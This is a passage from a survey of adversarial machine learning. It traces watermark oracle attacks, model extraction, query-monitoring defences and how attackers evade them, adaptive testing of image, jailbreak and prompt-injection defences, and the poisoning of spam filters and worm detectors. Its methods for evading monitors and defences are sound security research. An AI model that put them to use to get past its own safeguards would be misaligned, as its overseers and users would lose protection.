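Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek worked on the same problem for linear classifiers such as spam filters. In their 2005 method, as Quiring and colleagues summarise it, the attacker starts from a fixed position and searches along each feature for the boundary. The distance to the boundary reveals that feature's weight. This is the calculation at the start of this section. Quiring and colleagues add that El Choubassi and Moulin's 2007 watermark attack is very similar.

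Cox and Linnartz published eight years before Lowd and Meek, so the later work could be a rediscovery. Quiring and colleagues say that both communities had overlooked the similarity, which also suggests rediscovery but doesn't show what Lowd and Meek had read. Searching along one feature at a time is also fairly obvious.

Once companies began to sell access to models online, copying the whole model became worthwhile. In model extraction, an attacker uses a model's answers to build a copy, either to avoid paying for the original or to prepare adversarial examples against it. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues extracted several simple kinds of model, partly by exploiting the confidence scores that services returned along with their answers. For logistic regression, a linear classifier that returns a probability *p*, each answer gives one equation:

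*ln(p/(1 − p)) = w · x + b*.

*N* + 1 well-chosen questions are enough to solve for a model's *N* weights and one bias. A model with 16,384 inputs would take 16,385 questions instead of about 330,000.

Tramèr and colleagues also copied decision trees, which test an input's features one after another until the input reaches an endpoint, or leaf. The online service BigML returned a confidence score that they could use to tell leaves apart. They then ran a binary search along each feature to find where each leaf's region ended and which region came next.

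Neural networks have too many parameters for this, so attackers train a substitute. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues that starts with a few natural images and the target's labels for them. The attacker trains a rough substitute, moves each image a step along the substitute's gradient, gets the target's labels for the new images and trains again. The number of new images doubles each round. In Juuti and colleagues' own tests, returning labels without probabilities barely changed how accurately the substitute copied the target, but it made adversarial examples built on the substitute less effective.

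From about 2018, attackers could also build adversarial examples directly from labels, without training a substitute. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) tested two such methods on small colour images with 3,072 values each. Both methods start with an image that the network already puts in the attacker's chosen class and gradually make it look like a different picture.

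The first method uses a technique called NES to estimate a slope from random samples. Since the network returns no scores, the attacker submits 50 slightly altered copies of an image and uses the share that get the desired label in place of a score. Each estimate of the slope requires doing this at four points, which takes 200 questions. A full attack took about 325,000 questions on average. The second method, the Boundary Attack, alternates a random step along the decision boundary with a small step towards the target picture, and needed about 15,000 questions.

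The Boundary Attack may have been the first to make black-box adversarial examples by following the decision boundary, as Chen and colleagues say, but the Blind Newton attack had moved from one boundary point to a closer one twelve years earlier. By 2008, Teddy Furon and Patrick Bas were adding small indents, which they called snake traps, to a watermark's boundary to stop attackers from walking randomly along it.

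### One description for both fields

In Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018), in *Forgotten Siblings*, the published version of their comparison, the common formula for evasion has a companion for copying. The attacker wants a copy *f̂* of the hidden classifier *f* such that

*(1/|U|) Σ d(f(x), f̂(x)) → 0*.

The sum runs over a set *U* of test inputs, and *d* is 0 when the copy and the original agree and 1 when they don't, so the formula gives the share of inputs on which they disagree. If *f* is a watermark detector, a good copy lets the attacker remove the mark and forge it onto other images.

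Quiring and colleagues describe limits to this match. A classifier's boundary has to fit its training data, whereas a watermark designer can put the boundary almost anywhere that allows reliable detection. White-box attacks on classifiers also have no real counterpart in watermarking, because an attacker who knows the watermark has already defeated it. But an attacker who can only ask questions faces much the same task in both fields, so a defence from one may work in the other. The table gives the earliest work that Quiring and colleagues cite for each defence.

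| Defence | Watermark detectors | Learned classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Combine several detectors or classifiers built on random subsets of features | 2005 | 2006 |
| Return random answers near the boundary | 1998 | none |
| Choose among several hidden patterns for each input | 2008 | none |
| Make the boundary more complicated | 2002 | 2015 |
| Put snake traps along the boundary | 2008 | none |
| Also check that the input looks normal | none until their own experiment | 2015 |
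| Count questions close to the boundary | 2014 | none until their own experiment |
| Look for the pattern of a binary search | 2014 | none |
| Use hashing to compare questions | 2005 | none |

Lessons from the older field's failed defenses also apply to classifiers. El Choubassi and Moulin had shown by 2009 that if answers near the boundary are random, an attacker can work with a substitute boundary. According to Quiring and colleagues, watermarking researchers concluded that randomness and complicated boundaries slow attackers down without stopping them, and moved on to monitoring the questions.

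### A learning defence for watermarks

Biggio and colleagues proposed the first of the two transferred defences in 2015. An ordinary classifier gives answers even in regions where no real input occurs. Biggio's group added a second model that learns what normal inputs look like, so an attacker can't explore those empty regions freely.

Oracle attacks on watermarks often use images that look nothing like photographs. Quiring and colleagues used this fact to defend a watermark detector. They watermarked 50 greyscale photographs of 128 by 128 pixels and made ordinary variations of each, for example by compressing it or changing the brightness. The detector returned a random answer if the average distance from a submitted image to the three nearest variations exceeded a threshold.

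Without the defence, the Blind Newton attack removed all 50 marks. With the defence, it succeeded on 6% of the images at thresholds of 0.31 and 0.46, and on none at 0.23 or below. Very strict thresholds caused false alarms, reaching 4.47% at 0.02, but between 0.18 and 0.23 the detector stopped every attack and accepted all the harmless variations.

This is a good result against an attacker who ignores the defence. Quiring and colleagues did not test an attacker who starts from a plausible image and keeps to plausible images. They also warned in the 2017 version that the detector might reject harmless changes of a kind it had not learned.

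The 2018 version adds an attack that also applies a machine learning technique to watermarking. A neural network trained on 40,000 images, half of them marked, learned to imitate a watermark detector, and a gradient attack on that network removed the mark from all 250 test images. Attacks designed by hand for that watermark damaged the images less but required much more knowledge of its design. *Adversarial Machine Learning Against Digital Watermarking* (Quiring and Rieck, 2018) developed the idea further.

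### A watermark defence for decision trees

The other experiment used query monitoring to detect Tramèr's attack on decision trees. Searching for a boundary requires many questions close to it, and in 2014 Mauro Barni and colleagues had proposed that a watermark detector count such questions. Quiring and colleagues drew a margin along the edges of every leaf's region, sized so that little of the training data fell inside. For each leaf, they computed the share of questions that fell in the margin, and they averaged these shares over all leaves. They treated an average above 0.3 as an attack. Honest users, whom they simulated with data held back from training, never exceeded 0.2.

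In tests on five small datasets, the attacker recovered every leaf of the undefended trees after between 108 and 9,615 questions. When the service blocked the attacker after an alarm, the attacker had recovered only 9% to 20% of the leaves. When the service returned random answers instead, the attacker had made no further progress after a million questions.

Quiring and colleagues then let the attacker hide each real question among 40 random ones. The attacker still extracted all of the smallest tree, which had fewer than five leaves on average, after 4,412 questions, although they write that the whole tree cannot be extracted. On the other trees, the attacker recovered between 8% and 48% of the leaves. When the attacker could use a fifth of the training data as cover, with 40 cover questions for each real one, it recovered between 64% and 92% of the leaves, and with half of the data it recovered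 all of them. The defence therefore works best when outsiders can't guess what normal questions look like, which is hard to ensure for a model that classifies everyday photographs.

### Query monitoring after 2017

In both versions of their paper, Quiring and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet examined query monitoring in adversarial machine learning. Manish Kesarwani and colleagues soon proposed raising an alarm when a customer's questions had covered too much of the space of possible inputs. In May 2018, Juuti and colleagues presented PRADA as the first general technique for detecting model extraction. They cite both earlier proposals but consider them unsuitable for neural networks. Quiring and colleagues' paper is the only work on watermarking in their reference list, so it may have been their only source on that older field.

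PRADA monitors the distances between a customer's questions rather than the decision boundary. For each new question, it measures the distance to the most similar earlier question that received the same label. Juuti and colleagues expected these distances to follow a bell curve for honest customers. An attacker who generates images by taking steps of fixed size produces spikes instead. After 100 questions, PRADA begins applying a standard statistical test and raises an alarm if the distances fit a bell curve too poorly.

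On a model for handwritten digits, PRADA caught Papernot's attack after 120 questions and had no false alarms. Tramèr's attack on neural networks went undetected for 5,560 questions because it began with random images, but it also made slow progress. Road signs were harder because a threshold strict enough to catch every attack also raised many false alarms on a series of pictures of the same sign, which is what an approaching car would send.

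Juuti and colleagues cited Kerckhoffs's principle and tested an attacker who knew everything about PRADA, including its threshold. Such an attacker can add useless questions until the distances look normal. They estimated that this would take 3 to 10 additional questions for every useful one, and probably more, because they assumed suitable distances without producing images that had them. Several simple ways of producing such images failed. They also conceded that an attacker with enough accounts could spread the questions across them and avoid PRADA altogether.

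Later attacks evaded PRADA without any such effort. *ES Attack* (2020) describes an attack that generates its own training images from random noise, and reports that PRADA detected none of the 300,000 images tested. The paper's explanation is that the distances between images were too small. It also describes PRADA as too slow for a commercial service.

Chen and colleagues applied monitoring to adversarial examples in 2019. Their system temporarily stores each account's image queries and uses a neural network to reduce each image to 256 numbers, so that similar-looking images end up close together. If the average distance from a new image to the 50 nearest earlier ones is too small, the service cancels the account. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

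Both label-only attacks still succeeded every time, but the NES attack set off 6,377 alarms on average and the Boundary Attack 288. Both set off one alarm for every 51 questions. The system compares each question with 50 earlier ones and starts afresh after an alarm, so it was catching the attacks almost as early as it could. The attacker has to buy a new account after each alarm, so the protection depends on what an account costs. At a dollar per account, one adversarial example would cost $288 with the Boundary Attack.

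Chen and colleagues also designed attacks against their own defence. In "query blinding", a name they took from blind signatures in cryptography, the attacker rotates, brightens or otherwise alters each image before sending it, so that the queries look less alike but the labels mostly stay the same. Some alterations ruined the NES attack and a few improved it, but every version still set off at least a hundred alarms on average. The defence can't detect an attacker who builds the adversarial example on a stand-in model without querying the target.

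Chen and colleagues called stateful detection "a new class" of defences against adversarial examples. Watermarking researchers had already been monitoring sequences of questions for years. Venturini's 2005 proposal is probably the closest precedent, since it used locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar inputs the same short code. The dates fit a rediscovery, but claiming novelty for adversarial examples doesn't prove that Chen and colleagues were unaware of the watermarking work. They were not new to security, since one of them, David Wagner, had co-written the 2002 attack on the intrusion detector pH.

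Later machine learning papers traced stateful detection to Chen and colleagues. *Blacklight* (2020) names their system as the only earlier defence of its kind known to its authors. It also criticises the system for clearing its history after each alarm, because it then flags only a small share of an attack's questions and a persistent attacker can continue from other accounts. *AdvQDet* (2024) cites Chen and colleagues and two later papers when it introduces stateful detection.

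Copying has become harder to recognise. In an attack called KnockoffNets, the copier sends the model ordinary photographs from another collection and trains on the answers. *D-ADD* (2025) simulated this by sending one standard set of photographs to a model trained on another, and found that PRADA was not sensitive enough to catch it. PRADA is designed for a mixture of natural and artificial images, and these are all natural. Adding small errors to the model's probabilities doesn't help much either, because the copier can keep only the most likely label. *D-ADD* says that protection that is both effective and easy for companies to deploy remains an unsolved problem. It proposes a system that, like PRADA, judges all the questions from one account together. Such a system has less to judge if the copier spreads the questions over many accounts, as Juuti and colleagues had pointed out for PRADA.

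## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

PRADA's designers tested it against an attacker who knew its threshold. Cryptographers judge ciphers the same way. A team publishes its whole design, and other researchers try to break it before anyone relies on it. In 1997, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology invited proposals from around the world for a new standard cipher. Cryptographers spent about two years attacking the fifteen candidates before the institute chose one, now known as AES, in 2000. Designing and standardising a new cipher takes five to ten years, according to *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026).

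Cryptographers also say in advance what would count as a break. In one common test, the attacker chooses two messages, receives the encrypted version of one of them and guesses which it was. Blind guessing is right half the time. *CIPHR* (2026), a paper on protecting chip designs, writes the highest acceptable success rate as

*P = 1/2 + ξ(λ)*,

where *λ* is a measure of security such as the length of the key, and *ξ* is a "negligible" function, one that shrinks faster than 1/*λ*, 1/*λ*² or any other power as *λ* grows. The limit applies to every attacker with a realistic computing budget, including those who use methods nobody has thought of yet. Suppose the key has 128 bits and the attacker can try 2⁶⁰ keys, about a billion billion. The chance that the right key is among them is 2⁶⁰/2¹²⁸, or about one in 300 billion billion.

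Security proofs in cryptography usually assume that some mathematical problem is hard, and nobody has proved that AES is secure. People trust AES because many capable attackers have tried to break it and failed. Machine learning researchers can test their defences the same way, by having capable attackers try to break them.

### Why a list of old attacks says little

Suppose a company tries 1,000 known attacks on a new defence and none of them works. Write *L* for the list, *T* for all the attacks that the threat model allows, and *s(a)* for the success rate of attack *a*. The company has measured the left side of

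*max s(a) over L ≤ max s(a) over T*,

while its customers need to know the right side. The left side can be 0% when the right side is 100%, especially if the designers adjusted the defence until everything on the list failed.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, because the designer has to show that no attack works, while the attacker needs only one that does. They add that researchers developed existing attacks against earlier defences, so a new defence may stop those attacks only because they weren't designed for it. They borrow openly from security, citing Kerckhoffs and a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder on open design. They let a defence keep a secret only if its owner can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system.

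### Three rounds of broken image defences

By 2017 researchers had mostly failed to make image classifiers give the right answer on adversarial examples, and several groups were trying to detect such images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded all ten of the detectors they tested. They took three kinds of attacker from Biggio's 2013 paper: one who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but not the trained parameters.

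Six of the ten detectors were much weaker than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them, because the designers had tested them on weak attacks. Against a fully informed attacker, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker took it into account, the attack succeeded every time, with images only about 10% further from the originals than before.

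A tester who stops after one unsuccessful attack can also overestimate a defence. When Carlini and Wagner first ran an informed attack on a detector that used randomness, the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They worked out why, changed the quantity the attack minimised, and reached 98% success.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker who knew everything about them. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

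The usual attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's score. A defence masks the gradient when it makes the gradient useless to an attacker but doesn't get rid of the images that fool the classifier. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten digits, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising it to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, and raising it past 0.7 flips the seventh digit. Between these steps the gradient is zero, so a simple gradient attack stops. Athalye and colleagues got a usable gradient by replacing the steps with a smooth curve when they calculated it.

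The designers had combined this encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.031. The new attack cut that to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training without the encoding. The original results already gave reason to doubt the 80% figure, which came from an attack with full access to the defended network. An attack without that access, using images built to fool a different network, had reduced accuracy further, to 67%. An attacker with full access could have used the same method, so the full-access attack must have been working badly.

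Other defences masked the gradient with randomness or with a long chain of calculations that made it shrink to nothing or grow out of control. One defence resized and padded each image at random, and its designers dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random choices and reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. Watermarking researchers had already learned not to rely on randomness. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov had mistaken a failed attack on their PDF detector for evidence of a strong classifier.

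Athalye and colleagues also criticised the way people combine results from several attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 40% of images, and never on the same ones. Separate results would show 60% accuracy against each attack, but an attacker who picks the better attack for each image would reduce accuracy to 20%.

Almost none of the defences published by 2017 had been tested against an adaptive attack, but the share rose to a third in 2018 and to nearly all by early 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They took thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and defeated every one, although nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks. They had picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate for the whole field, but it does show that designers'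 own adaptive attacks can miss weaknesses in their defences.

Many designers had reused an attack someone else had built for a different defence. Others had set the attack to maximise a quantity that didn't correspond to success, so it would have failed even if it had found the maximum. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. All the designers who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

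Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Language models have since weakened that conclusion. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language model agents the code of published image defences and asked them to break the defences. One agent broke 13% of them, and another that used a stronger model broke 21%.

### How shared benchmarks changed the field

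Designers who test their own defences can unintentionally choose a weak attack or run a strong one with bad settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed most of that choice. Their AutoAttack has no settings to adjust and runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images the model still classifies correctly. Of the more than 50 published models they tested, all but one did worse than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10%.

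AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public ranking that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built from more than 120 evaluations. Watermarking researchers had shared a benchmark, StirMark, since the late 1990s. AutoAttack follows a fixed procedure but computes new images for each model it attacks.

RobustBench excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimisation loop on each input. These exclusions roughly match the three causes of masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues had identified. Croce and colleagues admit that the exclusions could bias the ranking, since a good randomised defence can't enter, but they accepted this to get more reliable results. They also flag results that look unreliable and invite people to submit adaptive attacks.

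What the benchmark measures is still only a limit on one side. The true robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right under every permitted change, and

*accuracy proved by a certificate ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack*.

A stronger attack can only lower the accuracy measured under attack. Certified accuracy is mathematically guaranteed, but it is often far too pessimistic. By 2021 the leading model on RobustBench kept 66.56% accuracy on small colour photographs when changes were limited to 8/255 per pixel. Three years earlier, Athalye and colleagues had measured 47% for adversarial training at practically the same limit, so the field had made some measurable progress despite producing dozens of broken defences.

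*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that AutoAttack changes images so much that simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images. This matters less than it seems to, because AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors, and Carlini and Wagner had already shown that attackers who try to evade them can succeed.

### Twelve language model defences

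A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences against either jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate was above 90% for most of the twelve.

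| Defence | Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Special marks separate trusted from untrusted text | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | every case tested |
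| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens text | above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden task | model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Where the same benchmark has figures for both kinds of attack, fixed attacks succeeded clearly less often, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

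MELON relies partly on a prompt hidden from the attacker, so tests of it directly measure how much secrecy helps. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about the defence and 95% of the time when they knew how it worked. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem either, as *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already found for images.

People were still better attackers than programs. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke all of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search broke 69% of them and the fixed attacks broke none.

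Other studies also find that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though not always by such a large margin. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites work by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks beat eight published defences more than half the time. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), attacks' average success rate against several defences on one small model rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

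A few defences have held up. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks on nine configurations over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but a filter written in ordinary code that checked replies before the user saw them leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a defence based on an agent's permissions let through 4.2% of fixed attacks and 2.6% of adaptive ones. An adaptive attacker can always fall back on the fixed attacks, so the lower figure suggests either a weak adaptive attack or chance, and the experiment had only three runs.

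### Forgotten lessons or harder problems?

Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers mostly test language model defences on old prompts or on general-purpose attacks that haven't been adapted to the defence. They call the state of adaptive evaluation "strictly worse" than it was in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. The figures from Tramèr and colleagues don't support this, since almost nobody ran adaptive tests even in 2017. But adaptive evaluation of language model defences was clearly worse than the work of 2020, when nearly everyone at least tried adaptive tests.

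Some of the designers of these defences had also worked on the earlier image research, so newcomers forgetting its lessons does not fully explain what happened. David Wagner co-wrote the attacks of 2017 and 2018, and later StruQ and MetaSecAlign. Chawin Sitawarin co-wrote StruQ and later the paper that broke it.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give another explanation: the problems have become harder to define, solve and measure. Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote both this paper and the one by Nasr and colleagues, so the two explanations don't come from opposing groups. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong and no pixel has changed by more than, say, 8/255, and a program can check both conditions. Nobody has a formal definition of a "harmful" answer from a language model, so researchers usually use another language model to judge answers, and that model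 makes mistakes and can be fooled.

An attacker may write any text, so there is no equivalent of the limit on pixel changes in image attacks. Text consists of separate symbols, so gradients are much less useful for finding attacks than they are with images. Even careful tests may be hard to repeat, because companies update their models without announcing it.

One of the old checks no longer works for language models either. If an attacker may change an image without limit, the attack should always succeed, because the attacker can substitute a different picture. If it fails, something is wrong with the test. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limit and no defence. A tester therefore can't know from a failed attack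 whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak. Schwinn and colleagues describe their work and an earlier version of Rando and colleagues' paper as concurrent and independent.

*RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, shows that testing against an adaptive attacker can be difficult even when researchers know it is needed. The paper reports trying a published adaptive attack, but in most configurations the attack never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. Because this attack was too weak to test the defence properly, the paper does not count its failure as evidence of robustness and claims protection only against fixed attacks.

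The argument from difficulty applies better to jailbreaks than to prompt injection. Rando and colleagues accept that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear, since an agent either sends the e-mail the attacker wanted or doesn't. Nasr and colleagues say that existing attack ideas were enough when they adapted them carefully and used enough computing time. Better testing was therefore possible in 2025, though it took far more effort than running AutoAttack.

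Rando and colleagues consider the more hopeful view that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. They agree that showing a real danger is useful even when nobody can define it precisely. For scientific progress, however, they want narrow problems with formal rules. Goodfellow made the same argument in 2018 to defend limiting attacks to small changes in an image.

### What the laboratories tested in 2026

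The large AI companies now test against adaptive attackers and publish some of the results. In February 2026, Anthropic reported prompt injection results by number of attempts. VentureBeat gives the figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. In one coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

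If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The lower figure suggests that repeated attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others, which a single average would hide. In June, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's tests) with a section on adaptive attackers, including a live bug bounty.

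OpenAI paid 127 people to attack a small model before and after the model received extra training. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports that their success rate fell from 36.2% of tasks to 11.7%, even though they made more attempts on each task the second time. OpenAI also trained a model to do the attacking. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that this model outperformed human attackers on a set of prompt injection scenarios, the opposite of what Nasr and colleagues had found a year earlier, though the paper warns that the model isn't better than people at everything.

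In August, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. Attacks hidden in material that an agent reads succeeded 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing to make sure they no longer worked, then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. A fixed list is useful for retesting old attacks, because a repaired fault can come back.

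Outside tests also suggest real improvement. In *AutoPI* (2026), none of four adaptive attackers broke more than 6.2% of the scenarios on Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic had trained to resist injection. Several of the older defences had failed at least 95% of the time, though against different attackers with different budgets. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) still concludes that prompt injection "is not solved". It finds that models resist less as the attacking model gets stronger, so a low attack success rate in one month's tests may not last.

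These tests are still less public than the ones cryptographers use. OpenAI describes its latest attackers as internal, so outsiders can't run them. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) accepts that hiding a well-built system's design can make it harder to attack, but argues from decades of experience that secrecy indirectly weakens systems. Secrecy also makes attacks harder to compare. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* sought to compare its attack with earlier adaptive ones but found few that it could reproduce. The public baseline it used instead broke 2 of 80 scenarios, and its own attack broke 6 with at most 25 queries.

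## Corrupting the training data

An attacker who supplies part of a model's training data can damage the model before anyone tests it. The damage depends partly on how much of the data the attacker controls, and theorists had worked out a limit long before the first published attacks on spam filters.

### The Kearns and Li limit

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), asked how many malicious examples a learning algorithm can tolerate. Suppose each training example is malicious with probability *β*, and the finished classifier may misjudge at most a share *e* of the inputs in each class. No algorithm can guarantee this if

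*β ≥ e/(1 + e)*.

For an error of 1%, the limit is 0.01/1.01, or 0.99%. A learner can't guarantee 99% accuracy once about one example in 101 is malicious, however much data or computing power it has.

The proof describes two worlds that produce identical training data. In world A, messages about invoices are legitimate and messages about vouchers are spam. In world B it is the other way round. The legitimate topic makes up 1% of legitimate mail, the spam topic makes up 1% of spam, and the rest of the mail is the same in both worlds. In each world, the attacker plants the spam topic among the examples labelled legitimate and the legitimate topic among those labelled spam. The planted topic then makes up a share *β* of the legitimate examples, and the genuine one makes up *(1 − β)* × 1%. The two shares are equal when *β* is 0.99%. The training data under each label is then 0.99% invoices, 0.99%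 vouchers and 98.02% other mail in both worlds, so the filter has to guess which topic is legitimate. If it guesses wrong, it misclassifies 1% of the legitimate mail.

The theorem assumes a very strong attacker, who knows the right answers and the algorithm's internal state and can submit anything as an example. It also requires the learner to cope with every possible mixture of honest data, so a particular filter might do better if its mail is easy to classify. Kearns and Li also proved that a classifier stays within the error *e* if it disagrees with as few training examples as possible, *β* is below *e*/4, and there is enough data. With 1% malicious examples, the error could in principle stay near 4%, though finding such a classifier may take an impractical amount of time.

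Random errors are much easier to tolerate than deliberate ones. Kearns and Li cite a proof by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird that some kinds of rule can be learned even when nearly half the labels are wrong, provided the errors are random.

The filter in the example can also lower its error by tossing a coin for every message about invoices or vouchers. It then misjudges half of the disputed messages in either world, an error of 0.5%. Kearns and Li wrote that their results also covered classifiers that answer partly at random, but the exact limit evidently doesn't apply to such classifiers. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proved that randomness can halve the best achievable error, and that no method can do better.

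### Worms, spam and network traffic

Several security systems of the 2000s learned from data that attackers could supply. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) and *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) each misled a program that learns to recognise computer worms. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) attacked a spam filter, and *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) attacked a network traffic monitor.

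| Attack | Attacker's share of the data | Damage | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm signatures, Newsome and colleagues | All worm samples, correctly labelled | Infected computers rise from 0.5% to 33% in a simulation | None tested |
| Worm signatures, Perdisci and colleagues | Half of the suspicious traffic | No useful signature in 44% of runs in one set of tests and 20% in another | None tested |
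| Spam filter, Nelson and colleagues | 1% of messages | 36% of legitimate mail misjudged | Screening each message, which stopped one of two attacks |
| Network monitor, Rubinstein and colleagues | 10% extra traffic on the affected links | Missed attacks rise from 4% to 24% | Learning more traffic patterns, which did not help |

A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to another. It can scramble most of its code in every copy, but a few bytes have to stay the same for it to break into the next computer. Newsome, Karp and Song built Polygraph, which collects suspicious traffic and looks for strings of bytes that all the samples share. Those strings become the worm's signature, and a filter blocks any traffic that contains them.

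In the attack on Polygraph, every copy of the worm at first carries 400 useless strings, and Polygraph includes them all in its signature. The worm then leaves one out, so the signature no longer matches. Once Polygraph has caught a new sample and corrected the signature, the worm drops another.

The simulation had a million vulnerable computers, and Polygraph watched 1,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses. A worm that picks addresses at random infects about 0.1% of the remaining computers between one visit to a watched address and the next. By the time Polygraph has *s* samples, the infected share is about

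*1 − exp(−s/1000)*.

Without the attack, Polygraph needs only five samples to produce a good signature, and the worm reaches 4,990 computers, or 0.499% (misprinted in the paper as 0.0499%). With the attack, Polygraph needs 400 samples, and the worm reaches 330,000 computers.

Polygraph's training data contained no false examples in this attack, since every sample was a real worm. Kearns and Li's theorem doesn't cover this attack because it assumes that later inputs come from the same source as the honest training examples, and the worm changed after training.

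Perdisci and colleagues had the worm send a harmless decoy with each real copy. The decoys shared some strings with the worm but lacked the bytes it needed to break in. Polygraph's designers had reported that it still worked when 80% of the suspicious traffic was ordinary noise, but carefully made noise could defeat it at 50%. Perdisci and colleagues say this happened "a majority of the times", which overstates their results. Polygraph produces three types of signature, and at 50% noise all three failed together in fewer than half the runs. With two decoys per worm, all three failed together in 62% and 85% of runs.

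According to Newsome and colleagues, the two groups of security researchers developed their attacks independently and at the same time. Newsome and colleagues recommended running the vulnerable program and watching what each sample does to it. This keeps decoys out of the training data because they don't break in, and keeps useless strings out of the signature because they don't affect the break-in. Perdisci and colleagues left such monitoring out of their study because they thought it worked for worms that attack applications but not for those that attack the operating system.

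The spam filter, SpamBayes, is a Bayesian one and gives each word a score:

*score = s/(s + h)*,

where *s* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *h* is the share of legitimate ones. In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends spam stuffed with tens of thousands of ordinary words. When the filter trains on these messages, the words start to look like signs of spam.

Suppose the filter has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and "quarterly" appears in 50 of the legitimate ones and 5 of the spam. The word's score is 0.09, and it rises to 0.68 after 101 attack messages that contain the word. A word that appears in 1,000 legitimate messages and 100 spam messages also starts at 0.09 but rises only to 0.16. The attack therefore does most of its damage through uncommon words, which appear in too few of the original messages to outweigh the attack messages.

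The 1% figure is also misleading, as Nelson and colleagues partly acknowledge. When attack messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained 6.4 to 7 times as many words as the entire original collection. At 1%, they would still contain about three times as many.

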